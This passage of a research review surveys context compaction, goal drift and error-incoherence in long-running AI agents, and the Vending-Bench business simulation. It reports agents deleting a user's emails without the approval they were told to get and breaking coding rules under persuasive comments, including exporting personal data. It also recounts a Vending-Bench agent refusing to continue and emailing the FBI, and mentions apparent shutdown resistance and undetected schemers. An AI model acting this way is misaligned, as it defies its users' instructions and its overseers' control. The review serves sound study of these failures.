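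If a fact has probability *r* of surviving each compaction, and nothing brings it back once lost, its chance of surviving *k* compactions is *r*^*k*. The chance of surviving ten compactions is 35% if *r* is 90%, and 90% if *r* is 99%. An agent can recover some lost facts by rereading its files, but it can't recover a rule that existed only in the conversation. It also couldn't recover a hidden plan that it had never written down.

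Tirmazi and colleagues derive a limit on what even a perfect summary can preserve. They use communication complexity, the study of how much information two parties must exchange to solve a problem. Suppose Alice knows the agent's whole history and sends Bob one message. Bob then gets a question that Alice didn't know in advance, and has to answer it from her message alone. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that, for a given set of questions and error rate, the shortest summary that lets an agent answer is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Bob answer. Existing lower bounds on the length of such messages therefore apply to summaries, whichever model writes them.

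For example, suppose an agent has listed the *N* software packages that a project uses, and may later have to say whether any one of *U* possible packages is on the list. The summary has to distinguish between all the possible lists, so it needs at least

log₂ (*U* choose *N*) ≥ *N* log₂(*U*/*N*) bits

For 1,000 packages out of a million, this is about 10,000 bits, or a little over a kilobyte. That isn't much, but a list ten times as long would need several times the space, no matter how the model worded its summary.

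In practice, a model can do much worse than the limit. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 web addresses into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and used Anthropic's compaction service to summarize them. They told the model in the prompt that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address was on the list. The model wrote about 1,800 characters describing the kinds of addresses it had seen. From these summaries, it got 50.5% to 55.5% of questions wrong in three trials, which is no better than guessing. With the full list in its context, it got 2% wrong.

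A standard data structure for this problem, a Bloom filter, would get about a third of the questions wrong at the same size as the summaries. The model therefore used its space poorly, but it also used very little space. Any method would need roughly seven times as many bits as the summaries to recognise every address on an arbitrary list of this length while wrongly accepting only 1% of others. An agent with a file system could avoid the problem by saving the list and searching it.

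The theorem covers a single compaction. A later summary can't restore information missing from an earlier one unless the agent finds it again elsewhere, so repeated compaction can only make the problem worse. Tirmazi and colleagues don't determine how quickly errors grow.

### How much compaction hurts the work

Losing information need not make an agent fail. To measure the effect on whole tasks, Salle and colleagues kept the OpenCode scaffold fixed and varied when and how it compacted. They used three benchmarks:

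- **PaperBench**, in which an agent writes code to reproduce a machine-learning paper. They used three papers.
- **ProgramBench**, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. They used two command-line file managers.
- **PostTrainBench**, in which an agent has ten hours to train a small language model to do better on a chosen test. They used two models and three tests.

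They first varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run on average, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest, all three averaged two compactions or fewer. The threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench with the lowest threshold and about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. They also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it compacted too rarely for its results to be informative.

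They then compared five methods at the 160,000-token threshold. These are the PaperBench results, where a dash means no clear difference from the default:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model summarizes its own history (default) | – | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Default, plus clearing old tool outputs | – | – | – |
| Default, plus saving the full history to a file | – | – | 0.24 |
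| Removing old reasoning before summarizing | – | 0.43 | – |
| A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary | – | 0.43 | 0.18 |

No method clearly beat the default on any benchmark. Surprisingly, saving the full history to a file didn't help, even though the summary gave the file's location. The agent may have had no cue to look up details the summary left out, or the summary and the agent's own files may already have contained most of what it needed.

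Salle and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind. They call the benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal never changes, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent's progress is on disk. GPT-5.3-Codex's result on ProgramBench supports this view, since nearly everything the agent needs there is in files and its score didn't depend on the threshold. Salle and colleagues contrast these tasks with OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of a long input. In earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, a GPT-5 agent with compaction scored 70.5 on a web-research benchmark but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs.

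GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with 16 or more compactions, while GPT-5.3-Codex began to decline after about eight. This suggests models are getting better at handling repeated compaction, though Salle and colleagues can't tell whether newer models write better summaries or have had more practice continuing from them.

The experiment had only two runs for each task and setting, and the PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support any conclusion. The scores also exclude runs that did not produce a valid submission. Such failures were common on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, although no compaction method consistently had more of them than the others.

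### Which instructions disappear

An agent can forget the rules it was supposed to follow without its score changing. ProgramBench has three rules against cheating, which forbid the agent from copying the original program, using the internet, or building on the original instead of writing its own version. Salle and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check which of these rules each summary still contained, and a human who checked 110 of the summaries mostly agreed with it.

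The summary prompt asked for constraints, but on average 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out 2.73 rules on average, GPT-5.4's left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's left out 0.51.

Fewer rules were lost than the simple *r*^*k* formula predicts. If every rule had the same chance of surviving each compaction, an average loss of 0.92 of the three rules at the first compaction would leave less than a tenth of a rule after the tenth, but about one rule was left. A model that includes a rule in its first summary may be likely to copy it into the next. The mix of models behind the average also changes from one compaction to the next. The GPT models compacted more often than Opus 4.6, so they probably account for more of the later summaries, which would raise the average loss even if no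 single run lost any more rules.

Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave instructions throughout, and found 269 constraints stated before a compaction. The next summary lost 19% of them overall. The loss was 6% for constraints describing a feature to build, 36% for those about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% for those limiting what the agent could change. A second AI judge, from a different developer, put the overall loss at 24.5% but also found that feature constraints were lost much less often than the other two types.

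Salle and colleagues suggest that models write summaries to help them continue the task. An agent needs to know what to build in order to continue, but it can keep working after forgetting which files it must leave alone. The finished code may also show what the user wanted built, but it won't show that the user asked for a review.

*Lost in Context Compaction* found much lower survival, with summaries and other shortened histories keeping only 17% of constraints on average. The main tests placed one instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material, some of it combined from many separate conversations. Open models such as gpt-oss-120b and smaller Qwen and Gemma models wrote most of the summaries. GPT-5.4-mini, a newer commercial model tested on longer histories, kept between 6.7% and 98% of constraints, depending on the material.

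The stitched conversations don't fully explain the low figure. The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, using records of agents working on those issues, and no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Different models probably explain some of the gap from Salle and colleagues' 81%, since the real sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

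*Lost in Context Compaction* also tested what makes an instruction more likely to survive summarization. On one dataset, retention was about 90% when the history was only 10,000 tokens long, and fell as the history grew. Summaries were more likely to keep instructions from near the end of the history. Calling an instruction important raised retention from 24% to only 38% with one model and prompt. As in the real coding sessions, summaries were especially likely to lose instructions about how to do the work.

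### Does a missing rule lead to a broken rule?

In their main text, Salle and colleagues write that cheating began before the first compaction, so constraint erosion couldn't explain why it started. Their appendix supports this only for Claude Opus 4.6. On the two programs in the main test, these are the points at which agents first broke a rule:

| Runs in which the first violation came | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
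|---|---|---|---|
| Before any compaction | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| After compaction, with the rule in the latest summary | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| After compaction, with the rule missing | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| At an unclear point | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the GPT models' violations came after the rule had disappeared from the summary. But their summaries left out most rules most of the time, so this could happen even if the omissions had no effect. For a fairer test, Salle and colleagues took runs with no violation before the first compaction and compared how often agents broke a rule after summaries that kept it and summaries that dropped it. Agents broke missing rules in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and rules still in the summary in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). Both differences suggest that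 dropping a rule makes violations more likely, but either could be due to chance.

The inbox experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* gives stronger evidence that forgetting a rule can cause a violation. The agent, which ran on gpt-oss-120b, needed the user's approval to delete emails. It never broke this rule before compaction. Afterwards, it broke the rule in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary omitted it (37%), but in only 2 of the 25 whose summary kept it (8%).

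The researchers then repeated the second half of each session with the same summary and mailbox, but this time the user restated the rule. The number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. The missing rule therefore caused many of the deletions, but restating it didn't restore the agent's earlier behaviour. A summary can also change the task. In one session, it turned a request for suggestions into an instruction to delete promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

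The experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* was modelled on a real incident. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, posted that she had told OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to confirm before acting, and then watched it rapidly delete her inbox. The paper shows that compaction can make an agent behave this way, but not that it did so in Yue's case. Deletion alone doesn't prove that the instruction was lost, since the agent in the experiment sometimes deleted emails just after the user had restated the rule.

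### Keeping rules out of the summary

The most direct remedy is to store constraints outside the summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that reads each user message, copies any lasting constraint into a separate list, and adds the list to the context after compaction. This kept 90% to 95% of constraints, depending on the dataset. On the hardest dataset, a summary prompt written to preserve constraints kept fewer than 40%, while the separate list kept 90%.

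The list of rules taken from the user's messages also improved behaviour. Models chose the action that respected the rule 93–96% of the time with the list and about 54% of the time without it, which is barely better than guessing between the two options offered. Reading the user's messages took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history. A working system would also need to remove rules that the user withdraws, and a list made only from user messages would miss rules that the agent found in a file.

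The system in Semenov and Dorofeev's *Beyond Compaction* (2026) never summarizes or removes the user's messages. The agent labels each stretch of its work as exploration or action, and notes which exploration each action relied on. When the context grows too large, ordinary software removes the oldest finished actions first, because their results are already in files. It removes exploration only after removing every action that relied on it. This process can't introduce false memories, because no model rewrites the whole history. The agent can still lose important information if it mislabels its work.

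Semenov and Dorofeev report that one agent session completed 89 tasks in a row, over 80 million tokens, with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with running each task in a separate session. This is evidence that old work doesn't have to interfere with new work. But the tasks could be done in separate sessions, so the agent didn't need to remember earlier ones, and the test provides little evidence about whether an agent can keep a single plan going for 80 million tokens.

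### Checking a summary before using it

Another approach is to catch a bad summary before the agent depends on it. Chen, Pan and colleagues describe an agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code. About 90% of the compaction failures they studied were omissions rather than distortions like this one. These errors are hard to notice once the summary has replaced the history, because everything the agent does next is consistent with the summary.

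A system called Slipstream lets the agent continue from its full history while a separate model call writes the summary. A judge then compares the summary with the agent's next few steps. If the summary lacks a fact the agent has just used, or conflicts with what the agent is trying to do, Slipstream corrects the summary before using it. Slipstream improved accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points on coding and web-browsing tasks and cut total running time by up to 40%, partly because the agent no longer had to wait for summaries.

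Slipstream usually has access to only the agent's next two to four steps. That is often enough, because Chen, Pan and colleagues found that most compaction errors that changed an agent's behaviour first did so within three steps. But Slipstream could easily miss the loss of a prohibition that won't matter for another 500 steps, because nothing in the next few steps shows that the agent needs it.

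### Splitting the context or searching it

An agent can also divide its work so that less text enters the main context. In context folding, a method by Sun and colleagues that Semenov and Dorofeev describe, the agent opens a separate branch for a subtask that needs a lot of text. When the subtask is finished, only a short message reporting the result returns to the main context. This kept the main history near 8,000 tokens while the agent processed more than 100,000 in total. The message is still a summary written by a model, so it can leave out something the agent needs later. The method also requires special training, which includes penalizing the agent for straying from the subtask or letting the main context grow too long.

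Zhang and colleagues developed recursive language models, which keep a long input outside the context window. The model writes code to search the input and calls itself on selected parts. According to Salle and colleagues, this method and context folding outperformed agents that relied on summaries. However, those tests supplied the long input at the start. During a long run, an agent creates much of its own history, including decisions and failed attempts that it may not know to search for.

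### Training models to work from summaries

Developers can also train a model to write better summaries and to continue from them. Cursor, which makes coding software, includes summarization in the reinforcement learning for its Composer model, so the model trains on tasks that continue after its context is summarized. But if the only reward is for finishing the task, it's hard to tell which summaries helped, because many later actions also affect the result.

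Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a more direct training signal. They compare the probabilities that a model assigns to each token of its next actions when it has the full history *H* with those it assigns when it has only the shortened context *S*. The training penalises the divergence between the two:

*D*(π(· | *S*) ‖ π(· | *H*))

Here π is the model's probabilities, and *D* is zero when the model would behave the same with either context. The model learns to write summaries that keep *D* small and to act from a summary as it would have from the full history.

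They tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with a 32,000-token limit and up to three compactions per run. The table shows the share of tasks it completed on a web-research benchmark and a coding benchmark:

| Training | Context | Web research | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32,000 tokens with compaction | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Reward for finishing the task | 32,000 tokens with compaction | 58.2% | 46.8% |
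| RECAP | 32,000 tokens with compaction | 62.8% | 51.1% |
| Reward for finishing the task | 128,000 tokens without compaction | 63.8% | 55.5% |

In web research, RECAP closed about four-fifths of the gap between training with compaction and training with the longer context, and in coding it closed about half. Rewarding better summaries wasn't enough by itself, and it slightly reduced the web-research score. The largest gains came from combining that reward with training on the actions that followed the summaries.

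These results suggest that at least some of the damage from compaction is an engineering problem. But RECAP's scaffold always kept the original task instructions word for word, so the experiment didn't test whether training prevents constraint erosion. It also doesn't show what would happen over dozens of compactions, when the model would work from summaries of summaries for most of the run.

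## Does an agent keep its goal over a long run?

An agent can stop pursuing its goal in several ways. It can forget the goal, for instance because compaction dropped the instruction from its context. It can give up the goal while the goal is still in its context, after reading arguments for something else in emails, news or file comments. It can also pursue the goal erratically, acting on it in one attempt and doing something unrelated in the next. Restating the goal helps an agent that has forgotten it, but may do little for one that reads the goal at every step and still acts on something else.

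*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) further divides forgetting into commitment drift and binding drift. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from later contexts. In binding drift, the context contains both the goal and the thing it concerns, but the model fails to connect them. For example, an agent's context might contain a client's records and a rule to leave them alone, but the agent might not apply the rule to those records. A scaffold can prevent commitment drift by putting the goal in every prompt, but that may not prevent binding drift.

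*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a check at the end of a task may reveal goal drift only after the agent has spent a lot of effort in the wrong direction. Researchers have mostly measured drift in artificial settings where every action clearly serves one goal or another.

### A stock-trading test

In 2025, Arike and colleagues had AI models manage a fictional firm's portfolio in a simulation. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimizing the emissions of the companies it invested in. Each simulated quarter, the agent received money and a list of stocks, some of which served that goal while others served a competing one, such as profit. News articles and emails from investors and staff then pushed the agent towards the competing goal, but none contained a direct instruction to change its goal.

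The drift score compares a run with pressure to a baseline run without it. If the agent put 80% of its available money into stocks that served its goal in the baseline, and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift and 1 is the maximum. Subtracting the baseline keeps ordinary investment mistakes from counting as drift.

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each setting. All four drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. After 30 steps, their drift scores were between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. With the profit goal, the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. But the drift nearly disappeared when a few extra sentences told the agent that profit was its only goal and that it should ignore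 emissions.

The models may have assumed that a plainly stated goal left room for investors' other concerns, as a human fund manager might. Forgetting doesn't explain their behavior well, because both versions of the prompt contained the goal throughout the run.

Drift was more persistent when the agent had to switch goals. In another test, the system prompt told the agent to maximize profit until the firm had $5 billion in assets, then switch to its main goal of minimizing emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. Agents drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, some of which had a profit phase of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally worse at selling stocks they no longer needed than at buying the right new ones.

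To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the system prompt didn't explain most of it. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies and tool calls with meaningless strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. An agent that copies nonsense also hasn't adopted a competing goal, but the score counts both as drift because it includes money left uninvested.

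They also had two models continue each other's histories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made some of the wrong purchases when it took over from GPT-4o mini, which it had never done after its own profit phases. GPT-4o mini did better when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These differences were usually not significant either, but they raised the question of whether a reliable model would stay reliable when continuing a bad history.

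### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-trading test with newer models between December 2025 and February 2026. They changed the score to describe the agent's portfolio at a single step *t*:

*D*ₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A*ₜ − *M*ₜ) / *B*ₜ

*A*ₜ is the money in stocks that serve the agent's goal, *M*ₜ is the money in stocks that serve the competing goal, and *B*ₜ is the total budget. If an agent with $100 million has $70 million in the right stocks, $20 million in the wrong ones and $10 million uninvested, its drift score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 50/100 = 0.25. For a fully invested agent, the drift score is the share of its money in the wrong stocks. Arike and colleagues' score was a total over the whole run, but this one can return to zero if the agent recovers.

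Under pressure to give up a profit goal, GPT-4o mini drifted again, but all the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted and had them continue it for 10 more steps. Several models continued GPT-4o mini's environmental strategy, even though the original goal was still in the system prompt.

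In a second takeover test, the agent had to minimize emissions for the first 32 steps and then maximize profit. GPT-4o mini completed the first phase and 10 further steps before a newer model took over. A third test involved no takeover. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, after which Menon and colleagues edited the system prompt to give it the opposite goal, without any message to say so. The results were:

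| Model | Recovered after taking over a run that had drifted under pressure | Recovered after taking over the 32-step run | Adopted the new goal after the prompt changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | Not consistently | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Not consistently | Not consistently | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Not consistently | Not consistently | Yes |
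| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Not consistently | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not consistently | Not consistently | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | Not consistently | No |

Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in every setting. The last column is harder to interpret than the others. A model that ignored the edited prompt was wrong about its instructions, but it kept the goal it had pursued for 15 steps, which could be an advantage in a long plan.

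Some models named the right goal but didn't fully act on it. After the 32-step phase, most invested their new money in profitable stocks but failed to sell the low-emission stocks already in the portfolio. In one run without a takeover, Qwen3-235B wrote that profit was now its sole objective and identified two holdings as prime candidates for sale. It then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell, even though the system prompt told it to use its entire budget, including past investments. This resembles binding drift, since the model had both the goal and the stocks in its context but didn't apply the goal to the stocks.

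Unclear instructions explain part of the problem. In the first takeover test, GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt had a sentence explaining that the budget included stocks the model already held. Most other models improved slightly or not at all with that sentence.

How closely a model follows its system prompt is also a poor predictor of whether it resists drift. When Menon and colleagues put a contradictory goal in a user message, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all 10 runs. Qwen3-235B was the next most likely to follow it, yet it readily inherited drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user, though they had reliably adopted the new goal when the system prompt changed.

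Inherited drift was much weaker in a second simulation, where agents ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room. Their goal was to put insured patients first, but reports of deaths and threats of bad publicity pushed them to put the sickest first. The score was the share of patient pairs that the agent put in the wrong order. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably after taking over a run that had drifted under pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio and therefore less confusing. The hospital score also depends on a model's values, because drifting here means treating patients by medical need.

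These experiments can't show what happens in very long runs. The trading simulations lasted at most about 50 steps, with 10 runs per setting, and the hospital simulation had 5 runs. In the first takeover test, every model continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so the results may depend on quirks of that run. All the models also now have successors. The evidence suggests that newer models rarely start to drift within a few dozen steps, but that many don't fully recover if their history already contains drift. This failure to recover is similar to self-conditioning, except that the model continues a mistaken strategy instead of a series of wrong answers.

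### Pressure from comments in code

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested drift in a more realistic setting. Agents in the OpenCode scaffold completed 12 programming requests in a row while following a rule in the system prompt. The code contained comments with arguments against the rule. For example, one rule was to make a payment service faster by trusting a stored login instead of checking it again, and the comments gave security reasons not to.

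GPT-5 mini followed this rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth request. An AI judge that looked for deliberate violations found the same pattern, so the model had not simply forgotten the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke it, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in one of 10 runs. When another rule told agents to write passwords directly into the code, both GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke it more often as the requests went on. They drifted much less when the rule was meant to promote security and the comments favoured convenience.

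The direction of drift therefore depended partly on the values the models had learned in training. The drift wasn't always towards safer behaviour. Persuasive comments led Grok Code Fast 1 to export users' personal data without anonymizing it.

The violations may not all have been failures to keep a goal. The comments ranged from a colleague's suggestion to a notice claiming that auditors had found a critical privacy violation and that the company now prohibited the practice. Many human programmers would stop and ask, or obey the notice. Agents also saw new comments at each request, so the rise in violations could come from growing pressure as much as from the length of the run.

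GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 also broke the password rule more often over time when there were no comments against it. The AI judge found no sign that these violations were deliberate, and Saebo and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to follow the rule. This failure is closer to forgetting than to persuasion, but it appeared over only 12 requests.

### Do failed attempts go wrong in the same way?

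An agent that pursues its goal erratically may do something different each time it attempts the same task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this kind of inconsistency by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

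Their coding experiment shows how the calculation works. They record a 1 if the agent's code passes a particular test and a 0 if it fails, and the target is 1. If the agent passes in a share *p* of its attempts, its average result is *p*. The squared bias is then (1 − *p*)², the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the total error is 1 − *p*:

| Share of attempts that pass | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
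|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

For a single test, error-incoherence equals the share of attempts that pass. Over many tests, it is roughly the chance that a failed test would pass on a fresh attempt. A high value means that retries could fix many of the failures, if the agent can start again. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly calculated the split from the probabilities models gave to each answer, but other versions gave similar results.

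The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned longer and on programming tasks where agents took more actions. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced it for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced it, because averaging *E* independent answers divides the variance by *E* without changing the bias.

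The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, but that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures on long, difficult tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

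### Variation between attempts is different from drift

Error-incoherence compares separate attempts at the same task, so it doesn't measure whether an agent loses its goal during one run. An agent could pick a different wrong goal in each attempt and pursue it flawlessly to the end. Its results would vary widely, so its error-incoherence would be high. Another agent could abandon its goal at step 200 in every attempt and always end with the same wrong result, which would make its error-incoherence zero.

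One experiment by Hägele and colleagues comes closer to measuring decay during a run. They trained small transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function, then had each model continue from its own previous steps. Error-incoherence rose as the runs went on. Larger models ended nearer the minimum, but their bias fell faster with size than their variance did, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Smaller models eventually got stuck, which lowered their variance and made them look more coherent. This was a toy task, and the result may not apply to an agent that can check its progress or read its notes.

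The measure also doesn't show how often a model fails. An online critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would count as extremely incoherent though it almost never makes a mistake. The last row of the table has nearly the same figures, for an agent that passes a test 99.9% of the time. The critique also notes that a broken model that always gives the same output would count as perfectly coherent.

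Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, accepted the point about the broken model and apologized for what he called sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post. The revised post now says that the measure describes what errors look like, not how often they occur. But he argued that the measure is still relevant to safety, because if a model's rare errors are mostly variance, any unintended goal it pursues is less likely to stay the same across copies or over time. The experiments mostly compare separate attempts, so they support the claim about copies better than the claim about time.

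Longer tasks are also harder, which could explain why error-incoherence rises with length. Difficulty doesn't necessarily raise error-incoherence, because a test that an agent always fails adds only bias. To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar in both groups.

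This controls for the difficulty of the question, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model inconsistent. Some wrong answers may seem plausible only after a long argument, so longer attempts could end in a wider range of answers even if the model never lost track of its reasoning. A model may also reason longer when it is already unsure. Hägele and colleagues did not establish the mechanism.

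Variance also includes failures that need different remedies. One attempt may fail because the model overlooked an instruction from much earlier in the run, another because it didn't look up a fact it needed, and a third because it had all the information but weighed it badly. Researchers could separate these cases by repeating failed attempts with the instruction restated just before the decision, or with a prompt to gather more information first. If restating the instruction fixed most failures, the variance would be largely a memory problem that a better scaffold could reduce.

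The critique also says the paper largely assumes there are no deceptive schemers. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome its developers didn't want. That is true if the tests catch it misbehaving, but a model that behaved well in every test and waited for a better opportunity would produce no errors to analyze.

### When different answers don't mean incoherence

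A model can also give different answers for harmless reasons. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues argued in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (October 2026) that a question may be ambiguous, or the model may have no preference between the options. They cite a case in which models appeared to resist shutdown but mostly stopped once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

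To reduce both problems, they wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. They put each question to a model 20 times, and an AI judge grouped the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the score is the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

and *e*^*H* is the effective number of positions. A model that gave one position 15 times and a contradictory one 5 times would have 1.75 effective positions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models averaged only 1.06, and each gave a single position all 20 times on between 71% and 94% of the questions. Graham and colleagues also reanalyzed Hägele and colleagues' data, and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size.

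The test suggests that some of the inconsistency in other studies comes from the questions. It is deliberately lenient, so it doesn't prove that these models are coherent, and it used single answers instead of long agent runs.

Models fine-tuned on narrow data to make them misbehave were much less consistent. Graham and colleagues asked one of them 20 times who it was, and it gave five incompatible identities. Adding ordinary data to the training restored normal consistency in a small trial on models with a political slant. Researchers often use narrowly fine-tuned models as stand-ins for misaligned AI, so experiments on them could underestimate how steadily a misaligned agent would pursue its goal.

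## What happens in year-long simulations and multi-day projects

The drift experiments ended after a few dozen steps, far fewer than a plan lasting months would need. Some researchers have run much longer tests, in which agents manage a small simulated business for up to a year. No single task is difficult, so when an agent fails, it has often lost track of what is going on.

### The first vending machine test

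In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. The two founded Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses. Each agent began with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find wholesalers, order products by email, set prices and collect the cash. It directed a second AI agent to do the physical work, such as restocking the machine.

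At each step the model received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. The software dropped older messages without summarizing them, but the agent could save information in a scratchpad and two databases. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 hours of real time.

Backlund and Petersson report results from five runs per model. One person also did the task for five hours. In the table, net worth includes cash and unsold stock, and the last two columns are averages.

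| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Sales stopped | Memory filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | day 102 | day 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | day 86 | day 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | did not stop | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | day 35 | day 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | day 71 | day 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | day 15 | day 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | day 8 | day 32 |
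| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | day 50 | day 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | day 65 | day 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | day 25 | day 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more than the human participant on average, but it sold nothing in its worst run. All nine models had at least one run that ended with less than the starting $500. The participant thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they played, but they played only once, which isn't enough to confirm that.

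### How one run fell apart

Most of the breakdowns began when the agent assumed too early that an order had arrived. A supplier's confirmation email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods were already there, though they often came later in the day. When the agent told its helper to restock the machine, the helper reported errors because the products were missing. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting for the delivery email or checking the storage again later.

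In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent concluded that the business was facing a system failure. It also wrongly thought that, under the rules, it would fail after ten days without a sale. At message 190 it searched the web for emergency contacts, and at message 245 it announced that it was closing the business. When its account was still charged the $2 fee, it interpreted this as theft, and at message 359 it wrote to the FBI. It refused whenever the software prompted it to carry on. "The business is dead," it replied at message 391, although it still had $476. The agent never recovered, and the run continued to message 1,076 but covered only about 18 simulated days.

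The original mistake did almost no harm. The damage came from the false explanation, because the agent treated it as true in every later message. Self-conditioning may have made this worse, since the recent history contained more and more text about a dead business.

Other models reacted differently to similar trouble. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which the software couldn't carry out, and continued for about 1,300 messages. The software's only response was an instruction to continue its mission. An explanation of the formatting error might have rescued the run. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up at message 245, but more than 800 messages later it noticed the date on an old email, worked out that its products had arrived, and began selling again.

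### Did the agents run out of memory?

Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day a model's memory filled and the day its sales stopped. They conclude that growing input length can't be the only cause of the failures.

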